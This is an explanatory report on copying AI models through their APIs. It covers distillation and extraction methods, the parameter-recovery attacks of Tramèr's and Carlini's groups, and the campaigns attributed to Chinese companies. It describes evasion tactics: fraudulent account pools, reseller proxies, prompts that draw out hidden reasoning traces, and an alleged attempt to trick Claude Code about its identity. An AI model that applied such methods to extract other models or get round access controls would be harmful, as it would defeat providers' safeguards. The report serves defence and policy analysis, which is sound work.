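# Designing access controls against the copying of AI models through queries

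## How a model can be copied through its answers

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output depends on its parameters (also called weights), which are numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers keep the parameters of their most capable models on computers they control and sell access. A customer's software sends a query through an application programming interface (API) and gets an answer back, usually at a price per token. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) point out in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* that this arrangement does not rule out copying even though it protects the parameters, because a customer can store the answers and train another model on them.

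Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller versions that cost less to run, as Anthropic notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Model extraction means reproducing a model's behaviour, or part of its parameters, by querying it without the owner's permission. A copier is anyone who uses a model's answers to train a rival model against the provider's terms. Security researchers have studied extraction for at least ten years. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse six Chinese companies of extraction, though they accept distillation itself as legitimate and useful.

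### From query to student

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a copying operation into four stages: the copier acquires queries, sends them to the teacher, trains the student and evaluates the result.

The choice of queries largely determines what the student can learn. A copier needs programming problems to train a model that writes software, and a broad mixture of queries to train a general assistant. Much of this material is already public. Liu and colleagues took only the questions from a collection of real chat conversations and from published test sets in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. Other methods start from a few seed questions and expand them with templates and follow-ups. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) used 10,000 prompts to imitate a plausible copier: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000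 open-ended requests.

The copier then sends each query to the teacher and keeps what comes back. Write *q* for a query and *r* for the response that goes into training. With a budget of *B* queries, the training set is

D = {(q₁, r₁), (q₂, r₂), …, (q_B, r_B)}

or D = {(q, r)} for short. In the simplest case *r* is exactly what the teacher produced. It may differ, since the provider can alter an answer before sending it and the copier can clean, filter or reword it afterwards. Building D takes no knowledge of the teacher's parameters, design or training data.

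The student rarely starts from nothing. The copier takes a model whose parameters anyone may download, one that has already learned a great deal from ordinary text, and continues its training on D. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning. For every pair, the training program computes how probable the student finds each token of *r*, given the query and the tokens before it, and then adjusts the parameters to make those tokens more probable. In symbols, it minimises

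−Σ log p(rₜ | q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the student's probability and the sum runs over every token of every response in D. With enough varied pairs, the student begins to handle questions outside D in the teacher's manner. The economics of copying rest on this generalisation, because a few thousand answers can carry over to requests that nobody ever sent to the teacher.

Finally, the copier tests the student on new questions. If the student is weak in some area, the copier can collect more answers there, though more answers don't always improve the student. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of queries from 100 to 10,000, two of the four methods they tried produced less capable students.

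### A small example: Stanford Alpaca

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) carried out the whole sequence on a university budget. The Stanford group started with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and outputs. They put examples from this set into prompts for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and had it write more instructions of the same kind, along with the outputs. The teacher therefore supplied both *q* and *r*. This produced 52,000 pairs for less than $500, or under one cent a pair. The group used LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, as the student. Fine-tuning it took three hours on eight A100 processors and cost less than $100.

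Five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's answer in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89.

That score is limited evidence, because the judges had built one of the two models and the test covered only single, everyday instructions, such as writing an email. The group also found that Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often than its teacher; for example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam rather than Dodoma. The $600 excludes whatever Meta had spent on LLaMA. It covered turning a model that continues text into one that follows instructions, a step that OpenAI had already paid to develop. Alpaca also took on some of its teacher's style, giving short answers because text-davinci-003 did. The group restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's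 terms barred developing competing models.

### Skill, resemblance and parameters

Jagielski and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish three goals a copier may have: task accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence. Task accuracy, or capability, is how often the copy gives the correct answer. Fidelity is how closely the copy's answers match the original's, including its mistakes. If the original names Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania instead of Dodoma, a copy that repeats the mistake gains fidelity but loses capability. Functional equivalence is the extreme case, in which the copy gives the same output as the original for every possible input. Training on the original's answers tends to fall short of this. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had the original's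 complete training data and settings and still reached a fidelity of at most 93.4%.

A copied model can score high on capability but low on fidelity. Liu and colleagues tested six extraction methods, each with the same teacher, the same smaller student and 1,000 queries. Model Leeching produced a student with an average accuracy of 61.05%, almost level with the best at 61.12%. Yet that student's answers resembled the teacher's least, scoring 0.073 on a measure of textual similarity, compared with 0.349 for the most faithful student. This is probably because Model Leeching keeps only the extracted answer and discards the wording around it. The accuracy figures call for some caution because the student could already follow instructions before the copying began, so not all of its skill came from the teacher. Even so, a provider should expect that a rival's model can gain valuable skills through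 copying and still sound nothing like the original.

The parameters themselves are the other possible prize. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied cloud services from Amazon, BigML and others that let customers query small predictive models. They listed several motives for an attacker: to avoid paying per query, to learn about private training data, or to find out what would slip past a spam or malware filter. The services returned a confidence value, meaning a probability, along with each prediction. For logistic regression, a simple model that weighs *d* input features, that was enough to give the model away. The probability is

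p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

and rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The attacker knows the input *x* and the probability *p*, but not the *d* weights in *w* or the constant *β*. Each query yields one linear equation, so *d* + 1 queries are generally enough to solve for all the unknowns. On Amazon's service, the researchers rebuilt one such model with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Decision trees on BigML required a different method and took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. The researchers had trained all of the target models in their own accounts. Each copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

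Returning only the prediction, without the confidence value, makes a model harder to copy but does not always prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues also tested attacks under this restriction. The attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries, but for several types of model the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

Exact recovery of this kind does not scale to a commercial language model, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did recover one layer of such a model in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model's last layer is a matrix *W* that turns an internal list of *h* numbers into *l* scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The number *h* is much smaller than *l*. In the LLaMA models, for example, *h* ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, while *l* is 32,000. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only *h* independent ways, whatever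 the prompts. Once an attacker has collected more than *h* lists, each new one is a combination of earlier ones, and counting the independent lists gives *h*. The same linear algebra gives *W*, up to a change of coordinates that more queries cannot determine.

Carlini and colleagues extracted this layer from OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20, and learned that *h* was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. For gpt-3.5-turbo they recovered only *h*, and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. The APIs did not return complete lists of scores, so the researchers reconstructed them using the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens and an option to raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers contacted them.

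One layer is too small a part of a model for anyone to run a rival service on it. Closing the features that leaked it was worthwhile, but does nothing to prevent the copying of a model's behaviour, because all six methods that Liu and colleagues compared work from plain text, without token probabilities.

### Answers as working, marks and exercises

Alpaca learned by imitating finished answers. A teacher model can help train a student model in several other ways, and a provider who guards only against imitation will miss them.

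A teacher's answer can teach a student model more if it includes a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer, also called its chain of thought. A training pair that includes the derivation of a maths result shows the student a method that may carry over to other problems, whereas the result alone teaches it little else. When Jiang removed the working from a teacher's answers, the student scored 31.4% on a mathematics test instead of 67.8%. Its programming did not suffer, perhaps because finished code already shows most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic reports that copiers have sought such traces from its model Claude, using prompts that gave Claude a completed response and asked for the reasoning that might have led to it. It attributes these prompts to the Chinese company DeepSeek.

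A teacher can also score the student's work. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers often use a separate model, called a reward model, as the grader. A copier can send the student's attempts to the teacher with a marking scheme and train on the scores, and Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude in this way. The student then learns from its own text, and the response *r* is little more than a number, so it contains almost no prose that could carry a watermark.

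Some methods fall between imitation and marking and compare the teacher's answers with the student's. In one that Liu and colleagues tested, the copier trains the student to prefer the teacher's answer to a query over its own. In another, a second network learns to tell the two models' answers apart, while the student learns to produce answers that this network mistakes for the teacher's.

Copiers can also use a model to write exercises for training the student. Reinforcement learning needs many tasks, and Anthropic describes copiers who aim to generate tens of thousands of them with Claude. The valuable part of the exchange is then the task, *q*, and the copier may get the solutions elsewhere or let the student find them by trial and error.

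### Theft of weights and permitted distillation

An intruder who steals the parameter file from a provider's systems has the complete model and does not need to train a student. Providers defend against this with general computer security, such as strict access rights for staff, encryption and network monitoring. A copier instead sends queries through the same interface that every customer uses and trains a student on the answers. The student is an approximation whose quality depends on the copier's own base model and computing power as well as on the answers. A provider can therefore have excellent security around its weights and still have much of the model's capability copied.

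Permitted distillation is harder to tell apart from copying because it is technically the same operation. A developer who shrinks its own model, or a customer whose contract allows training on the answers, also assembles a dataset D and fine-tunes a student on it. They differ from a copier only in having permission, and nothing in a query shows whether permission was given. A single distillation query is nearly impossible to distinguish from a legitimate one at the API, but Jiang's claim that the two are indistinguishable is too pessimistic when thousands of queries can be examined together.

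### Where a provider can act

A provider can intervene at four points in the copying process: when users get access, when they submit queries, when they receive answers, and after a copy exists.

Copying a model at scale takes many queries and often many accounts, so identity checks can make it harder before the first query is sent. Anthropic says it has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts.

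Once a customer has access, the provider can monitor their queries. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that requests data analysis with complete and transparent reasoning, which any business might send. It suggests copying when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The provider therefore has to assess groups of queries, and sometimes groups of accounts.

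A provider can limit copying more directly by changing the answers, either by leaving out token probabilities or reasoning traces for everyone or by altering what particular customers get. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Their suggestions include shallower reasoning and a silent switch to a less capable model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An honest customer who is wrongly suspected will get worse answers too, without knowing why.

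Once the provider has sent its answers, it cannot influence how the copier cleans them or trains on them. It can still check a suspect model for a mark it had planted in those answers, or compare the model's responses to a set of test questions with the original's for signs of copying. It can then use the findings to enforce its terms. Liu and colleagues found that neither kind of test was reliable across the extraction methods they tried.

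## Estimating the threat from the campaigns reported so far

A provider deciding how much to spend on these controls needs to know how much copying goes on, who does it and what they gain. Nearly all the public figures come from companies that sell the models or from the US government. Both have an interest in the answer, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the logs behind their claims. But the figures come with dates, volumes and the number of accounts involved, which allow some checks.

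### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax produced more than 13 million of them, concentrating on tool use and on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had more than 3.4 million exchanges on a wider range of skills, including data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. It later tried to extract Claude's reasoning traces.

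DeepSeek's total was a little over 150,000, about 1% of the whole. DeepSeek collected reasoning, had Claude grade answers, and asked for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably used these alternatives to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies went through reseller proxies. A reseller proxy sells access to a model through accounts it controls and hides who the real user is; US agencies call some of these services "transfer stations". The name on an account is therefore weak evidence of who is copying. Anthropic relied on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts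 shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers there through the metadata. Metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic checked the timing of the traffic against the company's published product plans.

Anthropic has high confidence in all three attributions. Evidence of this kind would be hard to explain as coincidence, but Anthropic described the metadata without publishing it, so readers cannot check the match themselves. Tracing accounts to particular researchers also does not show how many people in the company knew about them.

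Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A copier with a working pipeline can switch to a new model almost at once, so a safeguard added a few weeks after a launch may come too late to prevent much of the copying.

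### Larger campaigns since February

The reported numbers have grown a good deal since February. In a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to TweakTown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad). The table compares these counts with the February figures. All totals are minimums, and each daily average is the total divided by the number of days in the period.

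| Company | February disclosure | September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |
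| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – | – |

The June letter and the September report overlap in time, so adding their figures could count some exchanges twice. Not every exchange yields a new training example. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes it harder to divide the traffic between companies. Part of the growth may reflect better detection, but DeepSeek's daily average in July was more than five times its total in the February disclosure.

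### Volume per account and cost

Dividing the February totals gives a modest figure for each account:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 667 exchanges per account

A programmer who uses Claude every working day could reach that average in a couple of months. Anthropic did not say how long the accounts lasted, so we can't calculate a daily rate, and a few very busy accounts could have raised the average. Still, the figure shows why a limit on each account would miss much of the copying. In one case, a proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. A group of accounts run together by one operator is called an account pool, and no single account in it shows the whole volume.

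The September report gives enough data to calculate a daily rate per account for two such pools. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day, which is about what an occasional user might send. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, far more than a person typing questions would send.

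The cost of copying depends on the length of the answers, which Anthropic has not published. Assume that each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of output, at a price of $25 per million:

13,000,000 × 2,000 = 26 billion tokens

26,000 million tokens × $25 per million = $650,000

This leaves out the input, which can be long in agentic work because the model rereads files and earlier steps. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. At $25 per million for all of its tokens, MiniMax's share would have cost about $3.3 million to $8.1 million, which is too high because providers charge less for input than for output.

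Copiers may also pay much less than the list price. Chinese customers can buy access to Claude at discounts of as much as 70% to 90%, according to Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Such discounts would reduce the $650,000 to between $65,000 and $195,000. A company that trains large models can easily afford any of these sums, so price alone is unlikely to deter it.

### OpenAI, Google and the US government

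OpenAI had raised the issue a year before Anthropic's disclosure. In early 2025, it and Microsoft banned accounts they suspected of distilling OpenAI's models, and OpenAI investigated DeepSeek and other companies, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on China. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that, according to the memo, OpenAI had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions and reaching its models through third-party routers that hid the source of requests. The employees had also written code to collect answers automatically, according to passages of the memo that Just Security quotes.

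Besides its claims about DeepSeek, OpenAI told the committee in the memo that Chinese model providers and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" to anyone building a competitor, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). This claim is weaker, because much ordinary use would also help someone build a competitor.

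Google made its own accusation the same month in a report on distillation attacks by its Threat Intelligence Group. In written testimony to the House committee in April, Mahmood listed Google, Anthropic and xAI among the American companies that had accused Chinese firms of such attacks. That month, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing data on copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Their reports are useful corroboration because each company sees its own traffic, but all of them compete with the firms they accuse.

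The US government then made similar accusations. On April 23, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory, AA26-251A. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also list warning signs for providers.

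They allege that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its models at software engineering and customer service, and that StepFun used a range of Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic skills of its Step 4 model. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. According to Help Net Security, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' reasoning.

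The claim about Z.AI is consistent with Anthropic's account. Anthropic's count of 3.4 million exchanges comes to 6.8 billion tokens at 2,000 tokens each, and Anthropic also names Opus 4.8 as a target. But Anthropic shares technical indicators with the authorities, so the two accounts may be based on the same evidence.

### Checking the agencies' dates

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Most of the twelve did not yet exist when V3 and R1 first appeared.

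Later versions explain some of this, because DeepSeek kept updating both models under the same names. The table pairs some of the listed teachers with the next version DeepSeek released.

| Listed teacher | Released | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | R1-0528, May 28, 2025 |
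| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 21, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 5 and 7, 2025 | V3.1, August 21, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

Every teacher on the list could have contributed to some version of V3, although Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before R1-0528, which is hardly enough time to have shaped it. Even with the updates counted, the agencies' time window doesn't fit the release dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, so nobody outside Anthropic and its testers could have distilled it by the middle of that year. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 are also late for "mid-2025".

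The agencies' list also omits o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time of R1. R1 became famous for its reasoning, and OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of taking reasoning traces from its models. The listed teachers that predate R1, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, did not produce long reasoning traces. The list therefore offers little support for the claim that DeepSeek built the original R1 on reasoning traces copied from American models, though the agencies may have other evidence.

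The list for Moonshot is also careless. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose parameters OpenAI published for anyone to download and run. Its licence allows commercial use, so a company can run it on its own computers without needing false accounts or proxies. The agencies also list both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for one Google model. They may have gathered model names from intercepted traffic or code without separating copying from ordinary use. A provider therefore cannot rely on these lists to work out which of its models someone copied, or when.

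### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The agencies' most contested claim is that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to train Kimi K3. Kratsios had already made this accusation in July. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reported that he wrote that the government had "information" that this had happened.

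Moonshot had little time to copy Fable 5, which was open to the public for less than three weeks before K3 appeared. Anthropic published its safety documentation for Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within days the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had lifted the controls. Moonshot presented K3 on July 16, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

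K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and nobody trains a model of that size from scratch in three weeks, so Fable could only have influenced the last stages of training. Collecting the data in time was possible, since MiniMax changed teachers within a day and Alibaba reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, but using it well would have been harder. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that, given the timeline, Fable probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, but offered no proof. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers objected that the government had shown no evidence.

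Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This suggests that Claude's writing entered K3's training data, but the writing could have come from Opus, the class of Claude models that Moonshot had been querying for months. Anthropic's September report supports this possibility, since most of the Moonshot requests it describes went to Opus. The only distillation case in the report that involved Fable or a Mythos-class model was Zhipu's attempt on Fable, which Zhipu abandoned after Fable's safeguards obstructed it.

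The report covers only a selection of cases, and the government may know of others. Moonshot could also have used Fable for a later update to K3, but that would not support what Kratsios said in July. On the public evidence, Moonshot very probably trained on Claude, but there is no proof that it used Fable for K3.

### China's answer and the Chinese documents

Beijing has called such accusations groundless, according to The Insider. But when US Commerce Department officials raised the matter privately in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they defended it as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments. Reuters reported this in November 2026, citing a US official, in an article that The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

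China's defenders can also point out that American companies learn from rivals' models. According to Engadget, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models. The American company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Thinking Machines could do this legally because Moonshot publishes Kimi's parameters. These examples do not answer the charge that Chinese companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

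For the same article, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They show that distillation from American models has spread from research into industry, often openly. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models.

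Such projects are tiny compared with the campaigns that Anthropic reports, and they were published openly. The documents therefore show that the practice is common and respectable in China, but they do not confirm the use of proxies or false accounts. They also only partly support the agencies' suspicion of the Chinese government. Eight government bodies endorsed distillation for industrial use in a policy package in January 2026, but Reuters found no document instructing companies to distil American models.

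The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reviews papers from 2024 to 2026, and its findings are closer to the American accusations. Some of the papers study how to distil models without being detected, and much of that work came from researchers connected with the People's Liberation Army, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

### How much distillation contributes

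The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of Chinese companies' development strategy. Anthropic wrote in February that these companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

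Neither the agencies nor Anthropic has published a measurement behind these phrases. The agencies infer their claim from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale shows only how much the companies wanted the data. Measuring the data's effect would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, and no Chinese developer has published such a comparison.

Lambert made the most detailed independent estimate. In February he judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He took the data collected by MiniMax and Moonshot more seriously, since 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on ordinary text into a useful assistant. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, by comparison, came to about 20 billion tokens. He still did not consider distillation a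 crucial factor, partly because answers from a stronger teacher do not automatically improve a student, and some teachers make it worse.

Lambert's main argument is that reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. Most of the computing power in reinforcement learning goes to the student model's own attempts, which answers bought from another model cannot replace. He therefore expects distillation to matter less over time. He still thinks it is very useful when a company enters a field where it has little experience, such as research-level physics, because a few good answers can give the student a starting point.

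A researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils from other models, takes much the same view in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), arguing that distilled data mostly provides a cold start and that the biggest gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check. The researcher adds that Chinese companies could hire domestic experts to write comparable data, but prefer to distil because it is much cheaper. If that is right, blocking all copying would raise their costs and slow them down for a while. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts a temporary setback, more severe for independent companies than for large technology firms with their own data.

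There are two reasons not to treat these estimates as final. First, they come from people who build open models and use distillation in their own work, so they know the technique well but also have reason to defend it. Second, the volumes have grown. Lambert's verdict on DeepSeek was based on 150,000 exchanges, a small fraction of what Anthropic observed in two weeks of July. Anthropic also says that in its own experiments, fewer exchanges than these companies collected produced significant gains in coding, agentic work and reasoning, but it has not published enough detail for others to check this.

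The gap between American and Chinese models does not show how much Chinese companies rely on copying. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. A company that mainly copied would always lag behind the models it copied, but so would a company with less computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

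"Core" is therefore stronger than the public evidence supports. More likely, copied answers save a rival time and money, especially in skills where the provider is well ahead, but the rival still has to do most of the training itself. A provider has the most to lose in the first months after it releases a new capability, before rivals can train the same capability using other models' answers.

### The trade in conversation logs

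A copier can buy other people's conversations with a model instead of querying it. Reseller proxies can collect many such conversations, because every request passes through their servers, where the operator can store it with the answer. Their customers include university professors and students, software developers and hobbyists who cannot get American models in China by ordinary means, according to an investigation by the researcher Zilan Qian published by ChinaTalk. Uren lists the sale of these logs as one reason proxies can undercut official prices so heavily.

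Qian wrote only that the logs may have become a commodity. Anthropic has since reported that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts of conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors. MiniMax seems to have collected transcripts itself. Anthropic found a proxy service run by a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax, and infers that MiniMax set it up to collect conversations for training, since it offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models and not MiniMax's own.

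Other companies used their own customers' conversations. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. Xiaomi answered its users with its own model but later sent the same conversations to Claude. The forwarded material included names, company data and working passwords, and the people who wrote it had no reason to think Anthropic would receive it.

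Logs of this kind may be better training material than questions a copier invents. Lambert notes that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning dataset, and real users supply them for free. Their requests are varied, include real files and mistakes, and cover the work people want a model to do.

Identity checks can help against a proxy that relies on false accounts, because closing those accounts cuts off its access to the model. They do not help when the account is genuine. According to Anthropic, the transcripts that SenseTime bought came from intermediaries, such as third-party applications and routing services, that had logged their users' conversations with Claude and sold them. Such a business may have given its real name, paid its bills and served honest users. Stricter checks on those users would not help either, since the copying begins only after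 someone sells their conversations.

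## Choosing what to expose and through which channels

Before a provider checks any customer, it decides what its answers contain and which companies may sell them. The table compares eight arrangements, and large providers use several of them at once. The last column shows what honest users lose compared with the least restricted access.

| Form of access | What a copier can collect | Who holds the logs | What the provider sees | What honest users lose |
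|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The whole model, with unlimited answers, scores and reasoning | Whoever runs the model | Downloads at most | Nothing, though someone must host the model |
| API with token probabilities or scores | Text and scores | Provider | Accounts, payments and queries | Control over the weights |
| Text-only API | Text, with any reasoning it includes | Provider | The same | Scores for ranking and for spotting doubtful answers |
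| API that hides or summarises reasoning | Final answers and summaries | Provider, including the full reasoning | The same, plus the full reasoning | The means to check the working |
| Subscription apps and coding agents | Text, code and records of tool use, at a flat price | Provider, and often the user's own device | Accounts and use, though honest use can also be heavy | Unlimited use |
| Resale through cloud platforms | The same as from the API on sale | Cloud platform, and the provider if the contract requires it | Anything from full queries to billing totals | Some privacy, if both companies keep logs |
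| Third-party aggregators | The same as from the API, plus other users' conversations if the aggregator sells them | Aggregator, with a partial record at the provider | Queries, but often not who sent them | Some privacy, since another company handles the data |
| Vetted organisations only | Whatever a member can obtain | Provider, and often the member | Named organisations with a declared purpose | All access, for everyone outside |

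### What each answer gives away

Publishing the weights ends the developer's control. Anyone can run the model on their own computers, record its scores and reasoning in full, and train on them without sending the developer a query. A licence can forbid this, but the developer has no logs to reveal a breach. OpenAI accepted this loss of control for gpt-oss-20b but sells only hosted access to its strongest models.

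With hosted access, the provider chooses what each answer includes. Token probabilities help honest customers. A company that sorts support tickets can send the doubtful ones to a person, and a search service can rank its results by score. Token probabilities also help anyone training a student model to copy the provider's, because they show how close the other candidates came. A ticket scored 60% billing, 35% refund and 5% other carries more information than the word "billing". A text-only API withholds these scores. This also makes it much harder to reconstruct parameters, which Tramèr's and Carlini's groups did using scores.

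A provider can go further and hide the reasoning trace or replace it with a summary. There is good reason to do this, because the student in Jiang's test lost more than half its mathematics score without the working. The provider keeps the full trace in its own logs, but a customer who gets a wrong answer can no longer see where the reasoning failed. A customer can also still ask for a worked explanation in the answer itself, which is roughly what DeepSeek did in its prompts to Claude.

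### Caliber: adding noise to the scores

Some customers need scores, so a provider may not want to remove them for everyone. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose adding random noise to the scores only for accounts that a detector has flagged. A mistaken flag then just makes a customer's scores less accurate, so the researchers argue that a provider can flag accounts more readily than if it banned every flagged account.

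A model's raw scores, before it converts them into probabilities, are called logits. Caliber adds a random number to each logit zₖ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²:

z′ₖ = zₖ + εₖ, where εₖ ~ N(0, σ²)

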